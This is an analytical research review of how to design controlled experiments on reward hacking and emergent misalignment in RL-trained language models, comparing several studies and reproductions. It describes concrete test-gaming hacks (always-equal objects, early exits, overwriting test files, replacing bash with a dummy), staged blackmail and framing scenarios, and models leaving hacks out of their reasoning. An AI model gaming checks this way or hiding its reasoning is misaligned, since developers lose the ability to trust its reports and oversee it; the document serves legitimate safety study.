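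The larger drawback is that the models no longer train on the same tasks. The larger model gets harder problems, which may need longer programs or come with tests that are harder to fake. In *SpecBench*, the 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, so longer tasks alone could make the larger model appear to hack more. Even the two pools in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, which were chosen for a single model, differed in the source of their problems as well as in difficulty. Matching therefore removes a difference in need by changing the environment, which the size sweep was supposed to keep fixed.

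This drawback is smaller when the experimenter can adjust difficulty within one environment. An extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi makes the game harder without changing the rules, the checker or the available hacks. The experimenter can even keep the problems identical by setting a reward cap low enough that both models receive the same number of rewarded honest solutions per update. The experimenter could also use wrong tests, as *Shallow Beliefs* did, so that neither model can earn the reward honestly. Both models then need to hack equally, but the results show only how they behave when honest work earns nothing, which is unusual in a production run.

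### Models that decline

A model might not use a hack even if it recognizes the hack, can carry it out and needs it to earn the reward. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B model had the highest probe score of the models compared (0.82), so it could recognize the checker's weaknesses well. But it hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models of similar size. The paper suggests that the model's safety training reduced its hacking.

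Varying what the prompt permits is a more direct test. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* gave models either the rules of the game alone, an instruction to follow the rules, or an explicit ban on hacking. Hack rates fell with each stricter instruction for all five models, though not to zero, so some of the models' restraint depended on what the prompt allowed. Restraint can also be selective. In one game of Wordle, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to use a bug that revealed letters of the secret word because using it would break the rules, but then kept looking for where the word was stored.

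In RL, refusals have to be extremely reliable to keep a model from discovering a hack. A model that declines a hack 99.9% of the time still uses it once in 1,000 rollouts, or about once every four updates of 256 rollouts each. Golechha and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model under six system prompts, some of which encouraged hacking and one of which told the model not to hack. It learned to hack under all six, and fastest under those that encouraged it. A model that refuses to hack before training may therefore still learn to hack during it.

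### Evaluations with thresholds of their own

The tests that researchers run after training can also have capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Exfil Offer, uses rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. A model that can't decode the text can't give a misaligned answer. Golechha and colleagues found that most open models scored 0% on Exfil Offer, and they removed the test from their results.

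Let d be the probability that a model decodes the message, and m the probability that it then behaves badly. The test measures roughly d × m. Suppose a small model decodes 2% of messages and behaves badly in 40% of those cases, while a large model decodes 95% and behaves badly in 10%. The small model scores 0.8% and the large one 9.5%, so the small model looks far safer, even though it is four times as likely to misbehave once it has decoded the message.

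Researchers can measure d separately by asking each model to decode harmless messages. They can also repeat the test in plain English, though this may change the model's behaviour because a coded message suggests secrecy. If the small model's score rises sharply in plain English, the cipher probably caused its zero on the original test.

Weak models can also look more misaligned than they are. In another test, the original AI judge treated garbled reasoning as a sign of strategic thinking. Golechha and colleagues replaced all the judges with a single stricter one, which counts gibberish and confused answers as aligned. This removes the false positives, but a model that can't answer coherently then gets a perfect score. For comparisons between model sizes, it would be safer to count incoherent answers separately.

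## Removing or replacing a source of reward

An experimenter can also change only which outputs the checker rewards. In this kind of experiment, called a reward ablation, every run starts from the same checkpoint and uses the same tasks, algorithm and number of rollouts. Researchers call each version of the experiment an arm. If misalignment appears in the arm that rewards hacks but not in the one that doesn't, model size and environment diversity can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both arms.

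| Arm | What earns reward | What the arm tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patched checker | The same tasks, with the known loopholes closed | Whether RL on these tasks has the effect without the hacks |
| One exploit left open | Ordinary solutions and one kind of hack | Whether the model learned one trick or moves to whatever pays |
| True reward | Only solutions that do the intended task | Whether the effect needs a gap between the score and the task |
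| Random reward | Rollouts picked by chance | Whether RL updates alone have the effect |
| One component removed | A mixed reward without one of its sources | Whether that source is responsible |

A patched checker may still differ from the true reward, because it closes only the loopholes that someone has noticed. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* simulated repeated patching in five environments over 100 rounds of training. The models' scores peaked early, but the number of loopholes they had found kept growing. Many patches banned the visible form of an exploit but left the underlying flaw in the reward, so the models adapted to the wording of the patch. An experimenter should therefore measure the true reward in the patched arm too. If some rollouts score high on the proxy but low on the true measure, that arm still contains hacking.

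### A patched copy of the same environment

*Shallow Beliefs*, by Arun Jose and Julian Stastny, uses the patched arm as its control. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for 24 steps on their coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and described the available hacks in the system prompt. They then calculated a misalignment score by averaging ten measures. Eight came from conversations in which another AI model probed for bad behaviour. The other two were staged scenarios. In one, the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, and in the other it could frame a colleague.

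Misalignment rose as models learned to hack the reward, while runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise. Another condition kept the hackable reward but added a sentence to the prompt stating that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. These models also hacked, but ended up about as well aligned as models that never hacked. Misalignment in this environment therefore seems to have required reward for hacking, but that reward was not enough to produce it. Comparing only the two reward arms would not have shown that the reward was insufficient.

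Jose and Stastny mainly tested whether synthetic documents that present hacking as acceptable would protect a model as the prompt did. The documents did not. Models trained on them ended up more misaligned after learning to hack (0.37 to 0.55 per run) than models without them (0.25 to 0.36). However, the documents had already raised misalignment before RL began, mainly in the monitoring scenario, so the document-trained model needed its own patched control, which Jose and Stastny trained. An experimenter who compared the document-trained models only with the original model's patched control would have attributed to RL some of the misalignment that the documents caused.

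They ran each condition five times, or four times for the models trained on documents, and compared conditions with a permutation test. This test reassigns the runs to the two conditions in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. There are 126 ways to split nine runs into groups of five and four, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or 0.008, which is what they found for the effect of the documents on models that hacked. With three runs per condition, the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 2/20, or 0.10, so the test could not reach the usual 0.05 threshold even if every hackable run were worse than every patched one.

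### Switching the reward at step 180

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* tests most of the arms in the table, but introduces them midway through training. Beigi, Jin and Huang first trained their 14-billion-parameter model on the incomplete test harness for about 180 steps. By then, it hacked in about 40% of its answers and scored 0.74 on their probe of how well it understood the gap between the checker and the task. They then copied this checkpoint and continued training each copy under a different reward, without mentioning the change in the prompt.

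In three copies, they left a different one of the harness's three exploits open and closed the other two. Hacking shifted to the exploit that still earned reward. After 60 more steps, the model used the open exploit in 61% of its answers when that exploit was returning an object that counts as equal to anything, in 54% when it was adding a configuration file, and in 49% when it was exiting early. The open exploit accounted for 85–91% of all hacks in each copy. On the probe, the model's ability to explain the remaining exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit did.

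All three rates are higher than the 40% at which the copies started, so closing two of the three loopholes did not reduce hacking. It may have limited the increase, since the rate approached 65% with all three open. A developer who closes one loophole and sees no change in the hack rate can't conclude that the loophole was unimportant, because the model may have switched to another.

The hack rate of the copy trained on the true reward fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps and then to 0.03, while the share of honest solutions that passed both harnesses recovered towards 0.49. But its probe score hardly moved, ending at 0.71. Closing all three exploits gave a similar final probe score (0.73), and continuing with the original flawed harness gave 0.78.

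Beigi and colleagues applied the true reward to another copy of the model for 80 steps, then brought back the flawed harness. Sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, whereas the original model had taken 164.

General practice might also have helped the relapsed model discover hacks sooner, since it had already done about 260 steps of RL on programming problems and the original model started with none. A better control would train a fresh copy on the true reward for 260 steps and then switch it to the flawed harness. The earlier hacking would explain most of the speed-up if this copy needed 150 steps to start hacking, while practice would explain most of it if the copy needed only 30. The paper also doesn't give the number of runs for each copy, so the large difference is more reliable than the exact figure of 22 steps.

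The last copy received random rewards between 0 and 1. Over 70 steps, its probe score fell from 0.74 towards 0.15, the level of an honest model, and it rarely hacked. The model may have lost its understanding of the checker, or random updates may have damaged its ability to answer the probe's questions at all. Putting this copy back in the flawed harness would help distinguish these explanations. If the understanding were gone, hacking should take much longer than 22 steps to return.

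### Early and late removal

After 80 steps on the true reward, the model looked almost honest, but its probe score was still nearly five times the honest level. A model trained on the true reward from the start would presumably hack just as rarely but would have learned less about the checker. Researchers can therefore find out what a reward caused by comparing against a model that never received it, whereas removing the reward late tests how much of that effect further training can undo.

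The difference matters when a developer discovers a loophole halfway through a long run. If the developer patches it and continues training, the reward has been removed late, and a low hack rate afterwards is weak evidence of what the model would do if it met another loophole. To find out what the model would have been like without that reward, the developer has to restart from a checkpoint saved before the hacking began, which is expensive for a large model.

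A restart may not be enough if earlier outputs have entered the training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. One reward source, meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. It applied only when the prompt asked for that personality, but mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI removed the reward source, but its next model, GPT-5.5, had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more often. Its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples of the habit. OpenAI studied finished models without controlled arms, so we can't tell how much of the habit came from that data. Because such data may carry a habit into a new model, an early-removal arm should also exclude any data from models that received the reward.

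The repaired reward may also depend on when the repair was made. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected faulty rewards while a model trained on them, then trained new models from scratch on the repaired rewards. The repairs generally still worked, and in a pandemic simulation, longer training even improved the outcome. But in a glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when the new model trained for many more steps than the repair had covered. A repair that works for the last 50 steps of one run may therefore fail in a full run from the start, because the full run reaches behaviour that nobody checked.

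### Taking one component out of a mixed reward

Large runs usually add up rewards from several sources, and an experimenter can remove each in turn. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) did this with an agent trained for Linux privilege escalation, which means turning an ordinary account into an administrator's. All the runs started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and lasted 1,000 steps. The reward was either for success alone or also included a bonus tied to the number of rounds of interaction, a cost term, or both.

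| Success at step 1,000 | Without round bonus | With round bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Without cost term | 83% | 75% |
| With cost term | 87% | 79% |

The round bonus lowered success by 8 percentage points both with and without the cost term, so there is no sign of an interaction. But each checkpoint had only 100 test runs, so the standard error of each difference is about 5 or 6 points, and either difference alone could easily be due to chance. The bonus also looked harmless when the four versions were compared at their best checkpoints, where all of them succeeded in 87–90% of tests. An experimenter who reports only the best checkpoint of each arm may miss damage that appears later in training.

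Some reward sources seem to interact. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately would not reveal this combined effect. Testing every combination of three reward sources takes 2^3 = 8 arms, one of which has no reward and so needs no training.

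Removing one source of reward can also strengthen the effect of the others. Some versions of GRPO divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose three sources vary independently, each with variance σ² after weighting. The total reward has a standard deviation of √3·σ. Removing one source lowers this to √2·σ, so the advantages that come from the other two grow by a factor of √(3/2), or about 1.22. Any change in behaviour could therefore come from the missing source or from the 22% larger advantages of the remaining ones.

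An experimenter could avoid this by keeping the source but shuffling its scores among the rollouts in each group. The variance would stay about the same, while the scores would no longer depend on what the model did. But the shuffled scores are a random reward, and random rewards have their own effects.

### Random rewards are not a neutral baseline

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards can greatly improve a model's accuracy in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a standard benchmark. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding answers at random, each with a probability of one half, raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Llama and OLMo models usually gained little from the random and wrong-answer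 rewards, or became worse.

Part of the explanation is that the Qwen model already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers before RL, although it had no way to run the code, and these answers were much more accurate than the rest. After training on random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. This supports an objection from Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who argue that a claimed gain in reasoning from RL should at least exceed what better prompting achieves with the starting model.

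It is less clear why random rewards would strengthen a habit, since on average they give every answer an advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which caps how far one step can change a probability. If the cap is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards did not reliably produce the gain.

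Later studies dispute this. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to be a useful learning signal, and found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They propose that random rewards harm a strong model less because it produces few wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the benchmark in pretraining. The model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). On newly generated calculations, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

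Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide the most useful evidence for designing a control arm. They took two checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved on to more selected data. In 16 paired runs, they trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, accuracy on synthetic problems rose by an average of 0.6 points for the earlier checkpoint and 4.5 for the later one. With answers from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. The random rewards went to the same wrong answers in both models, so the explanation of Chen and colleagues can't account for the difference between them. Contamination is also unlikely to be the full explanation, because the problems were synthetic.

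Results varied widely between runs. One run raised the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0%, although the average gain for that combination was only 4.5 points. A safety experiment with a single random-reward run could therefore be badly misleading.

These studies measured mathematics, and it is unknown how often random rewards strengthen habits that matter for safety, such as flattery. Still, before using a model trained on random rewards as a baseline, an experimenter should compare it with the starting checkpoint. Suppose 1% of answers are misaligned before RL, 5% after RL with random rewards and 12% after RL with a hackable reward. The hackable reward adds 7 percentage points relative to random training but 11 relative to no training, and the experimenter should report both figures. A constant reward doesn't solve the problem, because the model doesn't change without a KL penalty or other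 extra term.

Comparing the random arm across model sizes is especially risky. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards. If an experimenter subtracts each model's random arm from its hackable arm, the difference could vary with model size only because the baseline does.

### When the arms learn different amounts

Closing a loophole can also reduce how much the model learns. On problems where honest attempts nearly always fail, some groups in the hackable arm contain both successful hacks and failed rollouts, so the model changes quickly. In the patched arm, nearly every rollout scores zero, so the model barely changes. It may then show little misalignment only because it is still close to the starting model.

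Late in training, the imbalance can reverse. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the models that learned to hack reached a hack rate near 100%. Almost every rollout in a group then earned full reward, so updates nearly stopped. A patched arm may still be learning at that point, so arms trained for the same number of steps may have learned different amounts.

The arms also produce different training data, because each model learns from its own rollouts. A model rewarded for exiting early soon writes few real programs. An experimenter could remove this difference by using the design of Mao and colleagues, storing one set of rollouts and scoring it differently for each arm. But in an ordinary run, a model repeats the hacks it has just learned and is rewarded for them again, which is probably a large part of why hacking becomes common. Training on stored rollouts would remove that feedback.

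One remedy is to compare checkpoints from the two arms that have reached the same reward. In the main run of Beigi and colleagues, the pass rate on the flawed harness climbed to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete one never exceeded 0.49. If a model trained on the true reward also levelled off at 0.49, its match in the hackable run would be a checkpoint from around step 100 or earlier, well before sustained hacking began at step 164. The two models would look equally safe because the matched checkpoint came from before the problem appeared. If the patched arm instead reaches the chosen score slowly, it will have had many more updates than the hackable arm, which also biases the comparison.

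The experimenter can also match by KL divergence from the starting model. One reason to do so is that forgotten safety training could look like misalignment caused by hacking. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence measured on the new task governs how much a model forgets of its earlier abilities. Developers often adjust the strength of the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes.

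But learning a rare hack requires a certain distance. If the model starts with a hack rate of p and ends with a rate of q, then

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With p = 0.0001 and q = 0.65, the distance is at least 5.3 (using natural logarithms). If the patched arm has moved a distance of only 2, the hackable arm's hack rate at that same distance is at most about 28%. Matching by distance can therefore remove much of the effect the experiment is meant to measure, and it removes more when the hack was rarer at the start.

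Two models can also move the same distance but change in different ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that a model can move far in ways that don't affect the reward, while a very small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between distance and forgetting was only 0.52, so distance accounted for about 27% of the variation, and matching models by distance would leave most differences in forgetting uncontrolled. Distance may be even less suitable for comparing models of different sizes. The 2022 study found that a policy with 6 billion parameters moved less than one with 1.2 billion over the same number of RL steps, so matching the two by distance would give the larger model more training.

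Each way of matching the arms has its own bias, so it is safer to save many checkpoints and plot misalignment separately against the number of updates, the reward and the distance from the starting model. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) similarly plots reward against distance throughout training. Its standard runs moved too far from the starting model and then came partly back, so a rule that stopped training at a chosen distance could have stopped them too early. If the hackable arm is more misaligned than the patched arm on all three plots, wherever their ranges overlap, unequal learning is an unlikely explanation. If the order of the arms differs between plots, the experimenter hasn't yet separated the effect of rewarding hacks from the effect of learning more.

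## Two reproductions that changed model and environments together

According to both reproductions, Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned to hack rewards in its production coding environments became broadly misaligned. Outsiders don't have those environments or the weights of Anthropic's model, Claude, so two groups tried to reproduce the effect in open models. Both groups' models learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues also found misalignment in some models and on some tests, while Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), found almost none. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied environments, but they also trained different models and gave them no information about the hacks, so the variety of environments may not explain the difference in results.

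### Three hacks in one kind of environment

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models from Olmo 3, a family whose developers publish the whole training process. They also trained OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b. The tasks were hard CodeContests problems, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%, so honest work earned very little reward. The checker had the same three loopholes as Anthropic's, which Beigi and colleagues also used: the always-equal object, the early exit and the added configuration file.

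In the prompted setting, the system prompt contained a description of these hacks and an instruction not to use them. All four models learned to hack anyway at most KL penalty strengths. In the document setting, the models had been trained on synthetic documents about the hacks, and the prompt didn't mention them. Both Olmo models learned to hack with both random seeds, and neither GPT-OSS model did.

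The researchers then ran four misalignment tests. One used open-ended questions from the first paper on emergent misalignment, and another used questions about AI alignment. Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague, the other two, are staged scenarios that Jose and Stastny also used. Monitor Disruption is the blackmail scenario. In Frame Colleague, the model can expand its own role by falsely claiming that a human manager broke a rule.

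The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses. The prompted runs shown are those where the researchers saw the most egregious misalignment, so they overstate how misaligned a typical prompted run is.

| Run | Overall score | Open questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, Olmo 7B, no KL penalty | 4.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1 | 18 |
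| Prompted, Olmo 7B, KL penalty of 0.02 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2 | 18 |
| Prompted, Olmo 32B, no KL penalty | 6.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7 | 27 |
| Prompted, GPT-OSS-20b, no KL penalty | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18 | 4 |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 65 |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 39 |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9 | 25 |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15 | 15 |

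Much of the Olmo models' misalignment comes from Frame Colleague. With seed 1, Olmo 7B's rates on the four tests add up to 77 percentage points, and 65 of those come from Frame Colleague. GPT-OSS-20b has the opposite pattern, with 18% on Monitor Disruption and only 4% on Frame Colleague. No run gets above 7.5% on either set of questions. "Broad misalignment" somewhat overstates these results, because a model whose whole character had changed should do badly on most of the tests.

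The overall score needs correcting before it is compared with another study's. In every row, it equals the sum of the four rates divided by six. Golechha and colleagues dropped two of the six tests in Anthropic's suite, but the score apparently still counts them as zeros. Dividing by four instead raises the range of scores from about 4–13% to about 6–19%.

They dropped the cipher test, which most of the models couldn't decode, and a test about the model's goals, where Anthropic's judge had treated evasive answers such as "I do not have goals" as misaligned. The judge made similar mistakes on the tests they kept. It could flag helpful safety advice for mentioning firearms, or a philosophical discussion of self-preservation in which the model rejected the idea. The replacement judge flags an answer only for clear signs such as evil intent, power-seeking or deliberate harm. This makes the scores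 more trustworthy for small models but harder to compare with Anthropic's, because the two judges could score the same transcript differently.

Each setting also had a no-hack baseline, a model that went through RL with the loopholes closed. In the prompted setting, most models scored above their baseline on the two scenarios, but GPT-OSS-120b barely did. In the document setting, Olmo 32B scored significantly above its baseline. Olmo 7B scored higher still, but its baseline had drifted towards misalignment too, so it is less certain how much of its score was due to hacking.

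Before any RL, the synthetic documents alone significantly raised the overall scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120b but not those of Olmo 7B and GPT-OSS-20b. Anthropic had reported no such effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, documents that presented hacking as acceptable raised the Monitor Disruption score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from about 0 to about 0.9 (on a scale from 0 to 1) before RL. Perhaps larger models draw more conclusions from such documents, but two pairs of models and a single Llama are weak evidence for that.

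Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, a standard method of causing emergent misalignment. This raised its overall score by only about 4 points and hardly changed its scores on the two sets of questions. Its scores of about 6% after RL may therefore be due as much to how this model responds to bad training in general as to reward hacking.

### Hacks that the reasoning leaves out

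Models trained with a KL penalty often learned to hack while their written reasoning still described an honest attempt at the problem. Without the penalty, the reasoning usually mentioned the hack, and misalignment was higher. The researchers hadn't expected the penalty to have this effect.

In June 2026, UK AISI repeated the comparison with three seeds of Olmo 32B, and the penalty made the reasoning less faithful every time. Qwen2.5-32B, a model from another family, left the hack out of its reasoning about 70% of the time without a penalty and nearly always with one. Models that openly stated the hack in their reasoning had about three times the misalignment rate of models that didn't.

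Openness and the KL penalty varied together in that comparison, so the team trained another model with the penalty and deducted 0.5 points whenever its reasoning and output didn't match (passing the tests earned 4). The reasoning became almost completely faithful, and misalignment was again much higher than in the models that hid their hacks. The penalty therefore doesn't suppress misalignment simply by keeping the model close to its starting point. A model may learn more from a hack it reasons about than from one it performs out of memorized habit. But Golechha and colleagues also list as a limitation that the misalignment tests may miss misalignment in a model that has learned to keep its real reasons out of its reasoning.

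Two laboratories could train the same model in the same environments and report misalignment rates that differ threefold because only one used a KL penalty.

### Varied environments and no hints

Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. The environments included bug fixing in real repositories, competitive programming with visible test cases, rewriting part of a software library without using the original, and a set of synthetic programming tasks written so that no single hack would work on all of them. Neither documents nor prompts mentioned the hacks, and they used no KL penalty. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily.

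The hacks varied much more than the three in CodeContests. The models overwrote test files, read the expected outputs and printed them, and created fake versions of Python modules. When a task asked for a compression algorithm, one hack saved the data uncompressed in a file and returned a short string in its place. GPT-OSS-120b also defeated the plan for the synthetic tasks by replacing bash, the program that ran the tests, with a dummy that always reports success. Both models found a hack that worked on every synthetic task, though it never became the most common one.

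Hacking spread to some environments outside the training set. The trained models hacked more often than the untrained ones on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task, and on School of Reward Hacks, where the prompt includes a crude scoring rule. They also cheated more against the chess program Stockfish. In another new environment, which tested whether a model would take more than its share of processors, GPT-OSS-120b grew steadily more likely to hack as training went on.

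Elsewhere the models did surprisingly little to find exploits. They tended to try the first one they thought of and then stop. In a maze environment, they could have searched the file system for the reward function and gamed it, but they seldom looked. The few times they did, the exploit worked.

Broad misalignment hardly appeared. Misalignment rates on the open questions were around 1%. On Anthropic's six tests, both models scored close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed Monitor Disruption both before and after training. An automated auditor found no significant difference between the trained and untrained versions of GPT-OSS-120b. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke misalignment by adding a prompt that called reward hacking unsafe and completely unacceptable, so that the model would have to disobey the prompt to earn reward. Hacking dipped but soon recovered, and the misalignment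 scores had not changed after about 50 more steps.

These null results are informative because the two models were capable of emergent misalignment and the tests could detect it. Both became misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov used supervised fine-tuning to replicate the original work on insecure code.

The RL training is a weaker part of the work. Kimi was harder to train and never found a hack in the bug-fixing environment. Late in its run, GPT-OSS-120b began to produce random tokens in a small share of rollouts. Yudelson and Ivanov discarded that part of the run, but they can't rule out that the same problem affected earlier checkpoints. A longer or better-tuned run might have gone further.

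### Which comparisons isolate a cause

| | Anthropic (2025) | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude | Olmo 7B and 32B, GPT-OSS-20b and 120b | GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi K2.5 |
| Environments | Production coding environments | CodeContests problems | Several kinds of coding environment |
| Hacks | The same three as in CodeContests | Three, each usable on any problem | Many, some usable only on certain tasks |
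| Source of knowledge about hacks | Documents or prompt | Documents or prompt | Discovery during RL |
| KL penalty | Not public | 0 to 0.02 | None |
| Broad misalignment | Strong and consistent | Inconsistent | Almost none |

Comparing Anthropic's result with either reproduction can't isolate the effect of any one factor, because the model, the environments and much of the training differ. Golechha and colleagues suspect that three hacks were too few to produce strong misalignment, but the comparison weakens that explanation, since Anthropic apparently produced it with the same three. If their study lacked the variety needed, the missing variety would have to be in the tasks around the hacks.

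Comparing the two Olmo models in their study comes close to isolating the effect of size. The larger model scored higher in the prompted setting (6.4% against about 4%), but the smaller one scored higher in the document setting (10.0% and 12.8% against about 6%). So even with the environment fixed, which model scored higher depended on how the models had learned about the hacks.

The most useful comparison between the reproductions is of GPT-OSS-120b, which both groups trained. Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no misalignment in it after varied hacking. Golechha and colleagues found only a minimal rise in misalignment after prompted hacking in CodeContests. In another of their runs, a configuration error gave the model both the documents and the prompt. GPT-OSS-120b learned to hack in that run too, and its misalignment score fell significantly.

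For the one model they share, then, the two reproductions agree. The higher scores in CodeContests came from Olmo and GPT-OSS-20b, which Yudelson and Ivanov didn't train. They think the choice of model is probably not the main reason the results differ, because supervised fine-tuning misaligned both of their models and the AISI team saw some misalignment in GPT-OSS. But the clear case of misalignment in GPT-OSS was GPT-OSS-20b. Also, supervised fine-tuning makes a model imitate text someone else wrote, whereas RL strengthens what the model already does, so a model could easily be vulnerable to one and not the other. The choice of model therefore looks like a better explanation than they suggest.

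If the model does matter, parameter count is unlikely to be the reason. Kimi, by far the largest open model in either study, showed no effect of training, and Olmo 7B had the highest scores. Earlier training is a more likely explanation. GPT-OSS and Kimi are reasoning models that had received their developers' full post-training, while the prompted Olmo runs started from checkpoints with only supervised instruction tuning. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post suggested that models without reasoning training are more prone to emergent misalignment from RL. The Llama model in *Shallow Beliefs* fits this pattern, but GPT-OSS-20b, which scored 18% on Monitor Disruption, doesn't fit it well.

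The synthetic documents are another possible cause. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that they may teach a model to think of reward hacking as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character. Olmo 7B scored more than twice as high in the document setting as in the prompted one, but Olmo 32B scored about the same in both. In *Shallow Beliefs*, with Monitor Disruption left out, learning to hack raised the misalignment score by 0.134 in the model trained on documents (from 0.298 to 0.432) and by only 0.033 in the original model (from 0.265 to 0.298). Documents seem to amplify the effect in some models, so the effect is likely to be smaller in a study without them. They can't fully explain the result for GPT-OSS-120b, whose score fell even with documents.

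### A general motive or a toolkit

Golechha and colleagues predict that more varied hacks would cause more misalignment. Their argument starts from the tendency of language models to learn the simplest solution that works. As an invented example, suppose that memorizing each hack adds 1 unit of complexity, and that a general routine for working out what the checker rewards adds 40. Memorizing 3 hacks is then much simpler than learning the routine, but memorizing 100 is more complex. Golechha and colleagues expect such a general routine to be more closely tied to the model's overall character, so that training it would change behaviour elsewhere.

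Yudelson and Ivanov raise the opposite possibility. A model that always uses the same few hacks might come to see itself as a reward hacker, which could affect everything it does, whereas one that needs different hacks in different environments might just learn a set of tricks without its character changing. They call this explanation somewhat post hoc and hard to distinguish from the explanation that the model was trained too little. They had expected hacks that a model can't memorize to generalize more.

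The GPT-OSS-120b results test one of these predictions better than the other. The model showed little or no misalignment after narrow hacking, so it had plenty of room to get worse. The general-motive hypothesis predicts that it would get worse in varied environments, and it didn't, which counts against the hypothesis, at least at this level of variety. But the same result is almost no evidence that variety protects a model, because a misalignment score that is already near zero can't fall much further.

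The uneven spread of hacking is better evidence for a toolkit of learned hacks than for a general drive for reward. A model with such a drive should exploit almost any environment where the score is easy to game, but these models often didn't look for exploits. However, they also hacked more on the non-programming parts of School of Reward Hacks, so they had learned something broader than a list of coding tricks.

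A defender of the general-motive hypothesis can reply that the training never produced a general motive, and so never tested what such a motive would do to a model's character. In the invented example, memorizing a dozen hacks would still be easier than learning the general routine. A hack like replacing bash makes this worse because it works on every synthetic task, which removes much of the variety the designers had put in. This defence is reasonable, but the hypothesis then predicts little until someone specifies how much variety is enough to produce a general motive.

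*Shallow Beliefs* shows that some misalignment can arise without varied environments. Its single environment had two hacks, one of which (ending the program early) works on every problem, and the models that learned to hack became more misaligned. This fits the toolkit hypothesis, which predicts the strongest effect from narrow training. But nobody has trained the same Llama model in varied environments, so we don't know whether that would have made it less misaligned.

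In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20b on a subset of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments for 50 steps, with 320 rollouts per step, and repeated the run three times. The model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38% on the programming problems of ImpossibleBench, but only slightly on bug-fixing tasks and on School of Reward Hacks. The model again seems to have learned a set of coding habits more than a general motive.

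They also gave copies of the model a character before RL. Using documents, supervised fine-tuning and RL, they taught it a short constitution of five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. In one version the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and in another they followed from loyalty to America. Both versions still learned to hack:

| Hack rate on ImpossibleBench programming problems | After RL in hackable environments | After RL on ordinary bug fixing |
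|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 52% | 0.5% |
| Rules grounded in a value | 13% | 6.4% |

The ordinary bug-fixing tasks had protected tests, and each control was a single run. For the model with assigned rules, the hackable environments clearly caused the hacking. For the other model, the gap is small enough that a second control run could change the conclusion.

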